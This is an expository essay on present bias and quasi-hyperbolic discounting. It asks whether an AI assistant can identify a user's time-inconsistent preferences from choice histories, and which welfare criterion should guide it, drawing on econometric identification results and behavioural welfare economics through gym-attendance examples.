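# Can time-inconsistent preferences be identified from behavior well enough to guide AI assistants?

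## Present bias, self-knowledge and what it means to identify them

Present bias is a tendency to give immediate costs and pleasures extra weight relative to all later ones. Someone with present bias plans on Sunday to exercise on Monday, but on Monday prefers to put it off, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent, because the person's ranking of two options depends on when they make it. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this in *Doing It Now or Later* with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that almost anyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would rather wait and do the eight.

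This matters to anyone who builds an AI assistant, because an assistant has to work out what a user wants, and much of its evidence is the user's past choices. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions run out. The revised Spec also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of a user's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

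Suppose a user pays for a gym every month but often stays home. The assistant could book a class, cancel the membership or do nothing. The right choice depends on why the user stays home, and several reasons may fit the record of payments and visits equally well.

### A markdown on everything that is not now

The problem in its modern form goes back to Strotz (1956), who considered in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* a person who chooses the best plan of future consumption and is later free to reconsider it. He argued that the person will generally not keep to the plan, even if all their expectations about their wants and means come true. This happens when the weight on a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, because that distance shrinks as the days pass. Strotz showed that a plan survives reconsideration only if the person discounts all future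 dates at one constant rate, so that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957.

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, supplied the formula that most economists now use, for a different purpose: they were modeling how much one generation cares about the next ones. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between one person's present and later wishes. He named it quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. The value that a person at time t puts on everything from t onward is

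Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

where each u is the pleasure, less the cost, that the person feels in that period. The long-run discount factor δ marks down each further period of delay by the same proportion. The present bias β, a number between 0 and 1, marks down everything after the present moment once. A lower β means a stronger bias, and β = 1 means none, which is Strotz's consistent case.

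The changes of mind come from β. Today, the person discounts both tomorrow and the day after by β, so it cancels when they compare the two days, and the later day gets δ times the weight of the earlier one. When tomorrow arrives, β no longer applies to it but still applies to the day after, whose relative weight falls to βδ. Laibson draws his curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. At those values, the later of two adjacent periods gets 0.99 times the weight of the earlier one when both are in the future, but only 0.59 times once the earlier one is the present.

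*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) argues that ordinary impatience, a low δ, cannot explain the same behavior. Someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow, and who discounts at a constant rate, must value a year from now at 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, of today. Nobody is that impatient over a year, so any noticeable discounting of felt costs and pleasures over a day or a week points to β below 1. For choices that span a few days, one can set δ to 1 with very little loss of accuracy. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that few studies have compared the β-δ formula directly with other discount functions. They favor it because they think nearly all of the departure from consistency concerns the present moment.

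### What people expect of themselves

A person who plans also has to predict what they will do when the time comes. The perceived present bias, written β̂, is the β they expect their future selves to have. It affects their choices only through their prediction of their own behavior, not through how they weigh today against later.

A sophisticated person forecasts their future bias correctly (β̂ = β). A naive person expects to have no bias in future (β̂ = 1), however often they have given in before. Economists worked with these two extremes until O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, modeled the partially naive person, who expects some bias but less than there will be (β < β̂ < 1). In their model this person is certain of the wrong number and never fully learns the right one. They defend this simplification as realistic enough. They also found that any degree of naivete,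 however small, can lead a person to severely procrastinate on a worthwhile task in some circumstances. So a good estimate of β alone would not be enough to predict what someone will do.

### A gym fee, a workout and a benefit

Suppose δ = 1 and β = 0.5. Paying a gym's fee lowers the user's utility by 1 today. A workout tomorrow would lower utility by 6 that day, because of the effort, and raise it by 10 the day after. The user can't work out without paying the fee, and doing nothing has a utility of 0.

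Today the plan to buy and go is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 1, so the user likes it. Tomorrow the fee is already paid, and going is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the user stays home.

Whether they buy depends on whether they foresee this. The naive user expects tomorrow's self to count the full benefit, find that −6 + 10 = 4, and go. They buy, then skip the workout and lose the 1 they paid. The sophisticated user foresees the −1 and doesn't buy. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. If the gym could force them to turn up, the sophisticated user would pay the fee, since the plan is worth 1 to them today. A user without present bias values the plan at −1 − 6 + 10 = 3, buys and goes.

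A partially naive user expects to go if −6 + 10β̂ is above zero, which means that they buy only if β̂ exceeds 0.6.

| User | β | β̂ | Expected value of going tomorrow | Buys | Goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Naive | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Partially naive | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | yes | no |
| Partially naive | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.5 | no | no |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | no | no |

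### Why the record fits more than one user

An assistant can observe only the last two columns. A user who does not buy may be sophisticated, with a β of 0.5, or may equally be a time-consistent person who dislikes exercise. If the workout has a disutility of 9.5 for them instead of 6, the plan is worth −0.5 and they are right to decline.

A consistent person can also buy and then skip, though this looks more like a lapse. They buy in good faith, wake up with a cold, find that the burden of the workout is now 12, and stay in bed. Economists call such a change in burdens or wants a taste shock. The person learns of it at the moment of choice, and an outside analyst never sees it. Strotz already gave uncertainty about future tastes as a reason why people pay to keep their options open. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, treat taste shocks as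 the main alternative to present bias in explaining delay. When the burden of a chore varies from day to day, someone with no bias may wait in the hope of an easier day.

A longer record may not settle the matter. Fifty missed workouts can't plausibly all be blamed on colds, but costs can vary all the time, and the user may know this when paying. Suppose the gym sells a new pass for each workout, the benefit is still 10, and each workout is equally likely to have a low or a high cost, which the user discovers on the day. The following three users have records that look alike.

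| User | Possible costs | Value of buying | Value of going at low cost | Value of going at high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (β = 1) | 6 or 12 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Naive (β = 0.5, β̂ = 1) | 4 or 6 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated (β = β̂ = 0.5) | 4 or 6 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

All three users buy the pass every time and go half the time. The naive user buys it expecting to always go, while the sophisticated user knows they will go only on the easy days and still finds it worth buying. But the three need different things from an assistant. When the consistent user stays home, the workout would have taken more effort than it was worth, so an assistant that pushed them to go would do harm. When the other two stay home, they give up a benefit of 10 to avoid an effort of 6, even though, the day before, they wanted to go.

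Researchers make the same mistake with real data. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin worry about colleagues who explain differences in behavior mainly by differences in present bias. They argue that people who smoke more than others are far more likely to do so because they like cigarettes more, face lower prices or had friends who smoked. They also list other psychological mechanisms that economists have confused with present bias. One is projection bias, a tendency to mispredict one's future tastes, which could also lead someone to buy a gym pass and leave it unused.

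### Identification

In *The Identification Zoo*, the econometrician Lewbel (2018) generalizes the question behind these examples by asking whether unlimited data of a given kind would reveal an unknown quantity. The quantity is point-identified if only one value is compatible with the data and the model. It is set-identified if the data and the model rule out some values but leave a range, and not identified if every value remains possible.

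Supply and demand is the textbook example of an identification problem. According to Lewbel, Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that a supposed upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More years of price and quantity data would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise without revealing the demand curve.

To judge why the gym user stays home, an assistant needs to know the payoffs (the workout's cost and benefit, and how much they vary), β and β̂. Suppose first that it knows the payoffs of the original example, with a fee of 1, a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10. The user buys and then skips. Skipping means that −6 + 10β is below zero, so β is below 0.6. Buying means that −1 + 4β is above zero, so β is above 0.25. It also means that the user expected to go, so β̂ is above 0.6. One purchase and one missed workout thus set-identify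 both numbers, with β between 0.25 and 0.6 and β̂ between 0.6 and 1.

Variation in the cost can narrow the range of β to a single value. If the assistant observes the cost each day, and the user goes whenever it is below 5 and never when it is above 5, then 10β = 5 and β is exactly 0.5. But this requires knowing that the benefit is 10. Otherwise, the cutoff shows only that β times the benefit equals 5, and every β up to 1 fits some benefit. The user could be biased, with a β of 0.5 and a benefit of 10, or consistent, with a β of 1 and a benefit of 5.

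A choice made in advance would break the tie. If the user decides some days ahead whether to go, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β cancels and the highest cost they accept equals the benefit. More generally, O'Donoghue and Rabin say that identifying β and δ requires some choices between immediate and future utility, and others between utility at two future dates. Identifying β̂ requires choices that depend on what people predict about themselves, such as paying today for something to use later. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that clean data on such choices have been hard to find.

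Bounds on β can be quite informative. In *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) designed an experiment to find them. A participant chooses between a small reward now followed by a large one in each of periods 2 and 3, and a large reward now followed by a small one in each of those periods. Choosing the first, patient option implies that β(δ² + δ³) is above 1. The experimenter then delays the two later rewards by one period. If the participant switches to the impatient option, β(δ³ + δ⁴) is below 1. Together, these choices put β between 0.57 and 0.60 if δ = 0.95, and between 0.65 and 0.72 if δ = 0.9. The experimenter does not need to know how much more the participant enjoys the large reward than the small one, because that difference cancels out. The bounds still depend on δ, which has to be determined with a second set of choices.

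Heidhues and Strack proved that the dates on which people finish a task can leave the present-bias parameter β entirely unidentified when the analyst does not know how their costs vary.

More data of this kind would not solve the problem. An assistant's estimate of how often the user goes has a standard error of about 11 percentage points after 20 passes and about 1 point after 2,000. But the consistent, the naive and the sophisticated user in the second table all go exactly half the time, so even 2,000 passes don't help the assistant tell them apart. It can report a single β for this user only by assuming something about the costs, and that β will look as precise as the attendance rate whether or not the assumption is true. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, and that the question of what a kind of data could reveal comes before any question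 of how to estimate it.

### Felt costs and dates of payment

The gym example assumes for convenience that the user feels the fee on the day they pay it, which is often wrong. The β in the formula applies to the moment when people experience a cost or a pleasure, and someone who pays a gym on Monday may feel nothing until a month later, when they have less to spend on something else. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this kind of delay the most natural assumption in most applications.

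What we can infer from a purchase depends on when the user feels the fee. Let the fee be F and take a naive user, who expects to go. If they feel the fee today, they buy when F is below 4β, so we can infer β from the highest fee they accept. If they feel it later, today's value of the plan is β(−F − 6 + 10). Because β multiplies every term, they buy whenever F is below 4, and the purchase gives us no information about β.

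Choices between sums of money have the same problem in a purer form. Someone who is offered 100 dollars today or 110 in a month, and who can borrow at 1 percent a month, should take the 110 however strong their present bias is. They can borrow 100 to spend now, repay 101 out of the 110 and keep 9. Another person takes the 100 because the rent is due and no bank will lend to them. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki explain that such choices are informative about people's budgets, while the preferences in the model concern consumption. Present bias can even lead people to want their money later. Laibson showed that a sophisticated person may lock savings away so that their future self can't spend them.

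Many participants in money experiments do not choose the option that leaves them richest, and O'Donoghue and Rabin call it an open question what these participants are doing instead. Experimenters have since turned to tedious work, which nobody can borrow or save, and the present bias they measure there differs from what money choices show. Records of when a user went somewhere, how long they stayed and what they had planned to do that evening would give an assistant better evidence than a history made up mostly of payments, renewals and refunds.

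## Deciding which preferences the assistant should serve

Suppose an assistant has such records, along with choices the user made in advance, and has worked out that the user's β is exactly 0.5. It can predict that on Sunday the user will want to work out on Monday, but on Monday will prefer to stay home. β only measures how far these two wishes diverge, so someone still has to decide which one the assistant should act on.

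A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, has a legal duty to act for a client with loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea to AI systems. In their procedure, the designer must assess the best interests of the people the system serves before checking whether it is loyal to them. For a present-biased user, the assessment of best interests depends on which standard of welfare the designer adopts. Economists have proposed several standards, which require different data.

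### One self or all of them

The long-run criterion judges a person's welfare by their preferences with present bias removed, which means setting β to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. An older approach treats the person at each date as a separate self and applies the Pareto criterion, which economists normally apply to groups of people. Under this criterion, one outcome is better than another only if at least one self ranks it higher and none ranks it lower.

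The two differ in the case of the gym user. Suppose the fee of 1 falls on Sunday, the effort of 6 on Monday and the benefit of 10 on Tuesday, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Economists usually assume that each self cares about the present and the future but not the past.

| Outcome | Long-run value | Sunday's self | Monday's self | Tuesday's self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and stay home | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
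| Buy and go | 3 | 1 | −1 | 10 |

On both standards, not buying a gym pass is better than buying one and staying home. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two standards often lead to the same conclusion, but here they differ on whether the user should go. Going is the best outcome on the long-run criterion, so an assistant should try to get the user to the gym. If every self has a veto, Monday's self blocks going, and the most the assistant can do is talk the user out of buying a pass they won't use.

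To apply the long-run criterion, an assistant needs to know how the user trades off costs and benefits that all lie in the future. Choices made well in advance reveal this because β cancels. The assistant needs an estimate of β only if it has to use choices made in the moment to infer the payoffs. The all-selves standard requires each self's ranking, including how that self feels about the past. Choices can't reveal those feelings, because nobody can choose their past. The usual assumption that selves don't care about the past has an odd result, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Saving all consumption for the last day of life always counts as optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan leaves the last self with less.

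### Leaving the conflict open

Bernheim and Rangel propose to work from choices alone, without asking what the person truly wants. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances, including the date of the choice. If the user picks the workout on Sunday and the sofa on Monday, neither counts as better. They proved that this rule never ranks options in a circle, and that it settles more comparisons than any other rule that never overrules a choice.

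It may still settle few comparisons. For a person with β-δ preferences who foresees their own behavior and chooses among streams of consumption, Bernheim and Rangel derived an exact test. Plan A is better than plan B only if A is worth more than B when A is discounted by βδ for each day of delay and B is discounted in the ordinary way, with β applied once. The discount on A compounds because the person might have to reach it through a series of daily decisions, each of them biased. With β = 0.95 and δ = 1, a pleasure 30 days away counts for only 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, of its full value in plan A, and a pleasure a year away counts for almost nothing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may therefore be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

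An analyst who wants sharper answers has to disregard some choices. One reason Bernheim and Rangel accept for doing so is evidence, from outside the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood the options. Without hard evidence, they would still set a choice aside provisionally if the circumstances made a misunderstanding likely. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps into the road after looking only to the left. The visitor plainly wasn't attending to the traffic, so nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit by a car. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, and they prefer to rely on choices made away from those cues.

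Applied to the gym, this test separates the two parameters. A naive user buys the pass because they wrongly expect to go, so a β̂ above β is a factual error. If they told the assistant in January that they would go four times a week, and went twice in the whole month, the assistant has good reason to set the purchase aside as a mistake. But a β below 1 need not involve a factual error, because a user who stays home on Monday may know how much effort the workout would take and how they would benefit from it.

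Bernheim defended this position again in 2016, distinguishing what people care about for its own sake from what they choose as a means to it. Someone who picks a yellow box because they misremember which fruit is inside has made a bad choice of box, but nothing is wrong with their taste in fruit. He argues that behavioral economics has documented many mistakes about means, and none that consist in liking something too much. He also doubts that people have a ready-made set of "true preferences", and thinks it more likely that they weigh their feelings afresh each time they choose. If that is right, an assistant that looks for the one real preference behind Sunday's plan and Monday's refusal may be looking for something that doesn't exist. The economist Robert Sugden has criticized much of behavioral welfare economics for relying on such hidden preferences. Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim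 and Rangel's framework survives his criticism, provided that economists rethink the normative basis of welfare measurement.

### When resisting is itself costly

So far, a user who does the right thing has lost nothing by being able to do otherwise. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, dropped that assumption. They consider someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch and at noon craves a hamburger. This person may order the vegetarian dish after all, but resisting the hamburger is unpleasant. Each dish x has a commitment utility u(x), which is its worth when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation utility v(x), which is its pull at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

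U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the dishes on the menu. The person orders the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one they order.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. The person orders the vegetarian dish because its u + v is 5, compared with 4 for the hamburger. Subtracting the hamburger's v makes the menu worth 5 − 2 = 3 to them, while a menu without the hamburger would be worth 5. If the hamburger's v rises to 4, the person orders it, and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

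An assistant that books the vegetarian restaurant helps this person in both cases. In the β-δ model, by contrast, removing an option that the user would have turned down anyway does them no good. The user's lunch history can't show which model is right, because someone who resists hamburgers with effort every day has the same record as someone who dislikes them. Gul and Pesendorfer's approach requires choices among menus. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they suggest offering people, ahead of time, a smaller early reward, a larger late one, or the freedom to decide when the moment comes. Anyone who strictly prefers a binding promise of the late reward to the freedom to decide must regard the early one as a temptation. If they are left free and take the late reward anyway, they have exercised self-control and are worse off than if they had been bound to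 it. Experiments on commitment can measure how often people choose to bind themselves.

Gul and Pesendorfer also showed that, in finite decision problems, their model can reproduce every choice a β-δ person makes. In their model, β measures the strength of temptation, and the person's preferences never change. The same choices, and the same β, could therefore come from a user whose preferences change over time or from one with fixed preferences who faces temptation.

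Gul and Pesendorfer judge welfare by what people would choose. If smokers would be better off with a higher cigarette tax, they should be willing to choose one, and if they vote it down, the model is wrong. Gul and Pesendorfer complain that other economists have recommended such taxes by maximizing the utility of the smoker's first self, "an agent who is long dead". Rasmusen (2012) notes that the best-known argument of this type, by Gruber and Kőszegi, does this. Gul and Pesendorfer add that the all-selves standard fails in the opposite direction, because it can block a tax that smokers would have voted for in advance. But their own approach also favors choices made in advance. It assumes that people are free of temptation when they choose a menu, and someone who is already hungry when they pick the restaurant may not be.

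### The case for the long view

The main argument for the long-run criterion is that choices made in advance agree with one another. A user asked on any day from Thursday to Sunday whether Tuesday's benefit is worth Monday's effort will say yes, and only on Monday will they disagree. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that this majority proves much. The long view has the majority if one counts dates, but the short view might if one counts the occasions on which people actually face a decision, since most people decide what to eat when they are about to eat it. Even if the long view is less common, it may still be the better one.

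They find more merit in an argument from coherence. Someone who fixes a whole plan at one moment judges all of it from a single point of view, whereas a plan that emerges from daily decisions mixes several. This argument doesn't require showing that the person misunderstood anything. If an analyst accepts it and disregards the step-by-step choices, the best plan in an ordinary problem of spending and saving is the one the person would choose at the very first moment. That plan is close to the one the long-run criterion favors if the first period is short, because β then distorts only the weight on that period. Bernheim and Rangel reach the same result from the all-selves standard, once they amend it to allow for every attitude that later selves might have to the past. This makes the long-run criterion less arbitrary than it looks, but an assistant would need some reason to treat the day the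 user installed it as the first moment.

One objection is that the present self may know more. The user who stays home on Monday may have slept badly. But if new information explained most changes of mind, we would expect them to go in both directions, and they often don't. *Time Preferences* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment in which 60 percent of thirsty participants preferred juice at once to twice as much in five minutes. When the choice was between 20 and 25 minutes, only 30 percent took the earlier, smaller amount. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) let people in rural Malawi revise earlier decisions about when to receive money. People revised toward the present more often if an earlier survey had measured them as present-biased, and also if the researchers had randomly assigned them to revise closer to the first possible payment date. This is evidence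 that new information doesn't fully explain these changes, although the choices concerned money, and a person who is closer to a payment may also have learned more about what they need it for.

No such experiment can rule out another form of the objection. Bernheim and Rangel observe that people may appreciate a need most accurately when it is immediate and concrete. On this view, the thirsty participants had a better grasp of what juice was worth to them, even though they had no new facts.

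A plan made in advance may be too strict because the user underestimates the effort it will take. The long-run criterion counts the effort of a 6 a.m. run in full, so if the effort exceeds the benefit, the user should stay in bed. An assistant can check the user's forecasts by asking on Sunday how hard Monday's workout will be, then asking again when it is over. If the Sunday answers are consistently too low, the assistant should defer less to the plan.

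The deepest disagreement is over whether present bias is an error. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Studying Optimal Paternalism*, treat it as one when they assess taxes on unhealthy goods. They argue that nobody should listen to economists who take it as an axiom that becoming a heroin addict is optimal for anyone who does so. That is persuasive about heroin, but it does not show that every β below 1 is an error. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a consistently forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being on each future day, and that such a person must be time-inconsistent.

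For example, suppose someone gives weight ½ to their well-being tomorrow, ¼ to their well-being the day after, ⅛ to the next, and so on. Tomorrow's well-being already includes some concern for the day after, so a pleasure on the day after counts directly, with weight ¼, and again through tomorrow's well-being, with weight ½ × ½ = ¼. Its total weight is ½, the same as that of a pleasure tomorrow. Pleasures on every later day also have a total weight of ½, which gives exactly β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Nothing in this person's attitude looks like a lapse. An assistant that set their β to 1 would replace their concern for the future with one it considered more suitable.

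O'Donoghue and Rabin conceded in 2015 that economists have no agreed welfare criterion, but predicted that long-run utility would come to be seen as the best single one. They advise stating which criterion is used and checking whether the conclusion holds under others. By that test, the assistant has a stronger case for advising the gym user against a pass they won't use, which is justified under both standards in the table, than for pressing them to go on Monday, which is justified only under the long-run criterion.

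### Asking users which choice they stand by

Bernheim and Rangel explain why showing the user both choices and asking which one they endorse does not settle which preference to serve. Before Monday, the answer is another choice made in advance, so it can hardly decide between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment. On Monday, the user answers with the very judgment that is in dispute. By Tuesday, the effort is over and only the benefit remains, so the user will naturally be glad to have gone. Asking which of these answers to trust raises the same problem, because that is also a choice made at a particular time, and the sequence has no logical end.

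Experiments that show people their own inconsistencies and invite them to revise their choices have the same limitation, and participants may also guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. These experiments can still uncover misunderstandings. If a user sees the two choices side by side and says they had forgotten about the cancellation fee, Bernheim and Rangel would accept this as a reason to discount the choice made without remembering it. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking what the user expected to happen than by asking which self they side with.

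### Predicting a choice and improving it

An estimate of a user's preferences can be good enough to predict what they will do but not to determine what would be better for them. The user in the earlier example goes to the gym whenever the effort is below 5, and may be either biased, with a benefit of 10, or time-consistent, with a benefit of 5. Both possibilities give the same forecast for every day, and the assistant can check that forecast against next month's attendance. On a day when the effort is 7, the user stays home. By the long-run criterion, this leaves them 3 worse off if they are biased and 2 better off if they are time-consistent, so an assistant that predicted attendance perfectly would still not know whether to encourage them to go.

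A choice made in advance would distinguish the two, and on the long-run criterion it would also show whether the workout is worth doing. The assistant would not need to know β for that, but it would need β to predict whether the user would turn up.

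## Estimating present bias from ordinary choice histories

The records an assistant starts with contain few choices made in advance. They are mostly logs of situations, choices and what followed. For example, a log might show that the user slept badly, skipped the gym, and was in worse shape the next day. Economists have estimated preferences from logs like this since the 1980s, for decisions such as when to have a child and when to replace a bus engine. They have also worked out that one can learn nothing about present bias from such a log without further assumptions or data.

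### A model of someone who thinks ahead

The standard tool is a dynamic discrete choice model. In each period, a person in situation x, which the analyst also sees, picks one of a few options. Option k brings an immediate payoff uₖ(x) and a taste shock, and it affects which situation comes next. The person picks the option with the highest sum of immediate payoff, taste shock and discounted future value.

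The analyst assumes that the taste shocks follow a known distribution and are unrelated from one period to the next. With the distribution that most researchers use, choice frequencies translate directly into values. Let sₖ be the share of occasions in situation x on which the person picks option k, and s₀ the share on which they pick a reference option, such as staying home. Then

ln(sₖ/s₀) = uₖ − u₀ + βδ(Vₖ − V₀)

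where Vₖ is the expected value of the situations that option k leads to, with δ alone discounting the periods after the next one. The log supplies the left-hand side. The analyst has to work out the payoffs, β and δ from it.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions about taste shocks. A bad knee can give a user the same reason to stay home for a month, but the model assumes that no such reason persists unless the log records it. Most applications also assume that people know the odds of each possible next situation, so that the analyst can infer their expectations from what actually followed.

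### How any β can fit the log

Suppose a user belongs to a walking club that hikes every Saturday. They go to the gym on half of all Fridays. When they go, they are in good shape the next day and join the hike 90 percent of the time. When they stay home, they join 50 percent of the time. The example ignores anything after Saturday.

The analyst starts with Saturday, the last day. Saturday's choice doesn't affect any later payoffs, so the formula gives the payoff of hiking directly, if staying home counts as zero. It is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in good shape and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 out of shape. The value of facing Saturday's choice, before the taste shocks arrive, is −ln s₀ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, which is the same in both cases, this value is 2.30 in good shape and 0.69 out of shape, so being in good shape is worth 1.61.

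On Friday the user goes half the time, so the left-hand side is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the formula becomes 0 = u + βδ × 1.61. The payoff of the gym session must be −1.61βδ. Whatever βδ the analyst tries, some level of effort makes the equation hold. With δ = 1, the possibilities include these:

| Assumed β | Implied effort of a gym session | Average gain from going, by the long-run criterion | Predicted gym attendance |
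|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.45 | 50% |

In the first row, the user has no reason to go more often than they do. In the last row, they are giving up a large benefit to avoid a trivial effort.

The same argument covers a longer history. The analyst has already calculated a value for each of Friday's situations, using the β and δ being tested, so they can move back to Thursday and again find the one payoff that matches the observed frequency. They can repeat this step back to the start of the log. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) established the result for time-consistent people, as Abbring and Daljord (2019) recount in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Researchers who assume consistency therefore tend to fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, instead of estimating it.

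*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extended the result to sophisticated people with present bias. For every β and δ, exactly one set of payoffs reproduces all the choice frequencies. Heidhues and Strack found that many values of β and δ can likewise explain when people complete tasks, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call a similar problem reward ambiguity.

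The "exactly one set" result depends on fixing the reference option's payoff at zero in every situation. Choices only reveal differences between options, so the analyst has to assume a payoff for one of them and can't test that assumption with any log of choices. In the example, the assumption means that an evening on the sofa is equally pleasant whether or not the user is fit. Suppose instead that being in good shape adds 1 to the pleasure of a Saturday at home and the same amount to the pleasure of a hike. The Saturday frequencies stay the same, but being in good shape is now worth 2.61. With βδ = 0.5, the effort of a gym session must then be 1.30 instead of 0.80. An assistant that used the lower figure to predict how the user would respond to an easier workout or a closer gym could be wrong even if it had the right β.

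### A variable that changes only the future

To get further, the analyst needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable changes the value of the future but not the payoff of acting now.

Suppose the club sometimes calls off a hike by Friday morning. The user goes to the gym on 50 percent of the Fridays before a hike, and on 31 percent of the others. When there is no hike, being in shape has no payoff on Saturday, so the log odds of going, ln(0.31/0.69) = −0.80, equal the payoff of the gym session itself. The prospect of a hike raises the log odds by 0.80. Since being in shape for a hike is worth 1.61, βδ is 0.80/1.61, or 0.5. Over a single day δ is very close to 1, so β is also about 0.5. The user's self-knowledge doesn't affect the calculation, because after Friday there is no later choice that present bias could affect.

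The calculation fails if the club cancels because of rain and the user dislikes walking to the gym in the rain. The cancellation then coincides with a change in the payoff of going now, and the analyst mistakes a dislike of getting wet for concern about the future. Researchers therefore look for variables that change future payoffs but not the current one, such as the expected resale price of a textbook or the expected quality of future games for a console. An assistant might be able to use a loyalty card that earns a free coffee after ten purchases, because the ninth coffee tastes the same as the second but leaves the user much closer to the free one.

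Abbring and Daljord proved that one such variable is not enough in general to pin down an ordinary discount factor, though many applied papers assume it is. Most habits have no set last day, so the discount factor affects the value of every future day, and the equation for it can have several solutions. One restriction narrows the possibilities to a finite list, if values close to 1 are left out. Papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar for a stronger result, but that result requires a different restriction, which applies to a mixture of present and future payoffs and is hard to check in practice. Exclusion restrictions can be tested against data, because if no discount factor solves the equation, something in the model is wrong.

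All of this assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the taste shocks. Abbring and Daljord report that if the distribution is restricted only by some regularity conditions, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data again.

### Telling β from δ

When choices are six months or a year apart, an analyst has to separate present bias (β) from ordinary discounting (δ), because a low βδ could come from ordinary impatience. Abbring and colleagues show how to do this with three periods and a sophisticated person, meaning one who anticipates their own present bias.

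The choice in period 2 weighs period 2 against period 3, the last one. An exclusion restriction there gives βδ, as with the hikes. Further restrictions in the same period only give βδ again. In period 1, however, the person looks ahead to two later periods and weighs one against the other by δ alone, while foreseeing that their period-2 self will use βδ. The value they put on a period-2 situation is, up to a constant,

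V₂ = m₂ + βδA + (δ − βδ)B

Here m₂ is −ln s₀ for that situation in period 2. A is the expected value of period 3 if the person picks the reference option in period 2, and B is the expected value of period 3 given the choices they tend to make. The first two terms are the value of the situation to the period-2 self. The third corrects for the weight on period 3 that the period-2 self leaves out, and it is zero for a time-consistent person. m₂, A and B can be computed from the log, and βδ is already known from period-2 choices, so δ is the only unknown. A second exclusion restriction, in period 1, determines it.

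With longer horizons, the equations again have several solutions, but Abbring and colleagues proved that two restrictions leave a finite number of pairs of β and δ, except in degenerate cases. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) uses a different argument to get a single solution for sophisticated people over a finite horizon.

Even if β and δ have a single solution in principle, the estimates can be too noisy to use. In the formula above, δ appears without β only in the last term, and that term may be small. Suppose βδ is 0.4 and the variable in the period-1 restriction shifts B by 0.2. Then an error of 0.01 in the measured log odds moves the estimate of δ by 0.01/(0.4 × 0.2), or 0.125. If the true values are β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the analyst would report β = 0.64 and δ = 0.625. Near 50 percent attendance, an error of 0.01 in the log odds is a quarter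 of a percentage point, and reducing the standard error to that size takes about 40,000 observations, more gym decisions than any one user makes.

Abbring and colleagues ran a simulation with β at 0.8, δ at 0.5 and a million simulated people. When they used the exact choice probabilities, they recovered both parameters. When they drew 100 data sets with ordinary sampling error, the estimates spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the product was fairly precise even though β and δ individually were not. They then fitted a model without present bias to the same kind of data and got a discount factor of 0.40. An analyst who assumes consistent preferences would therefore conclude that the person is very impatient, and might see no sign that the model is wrong.

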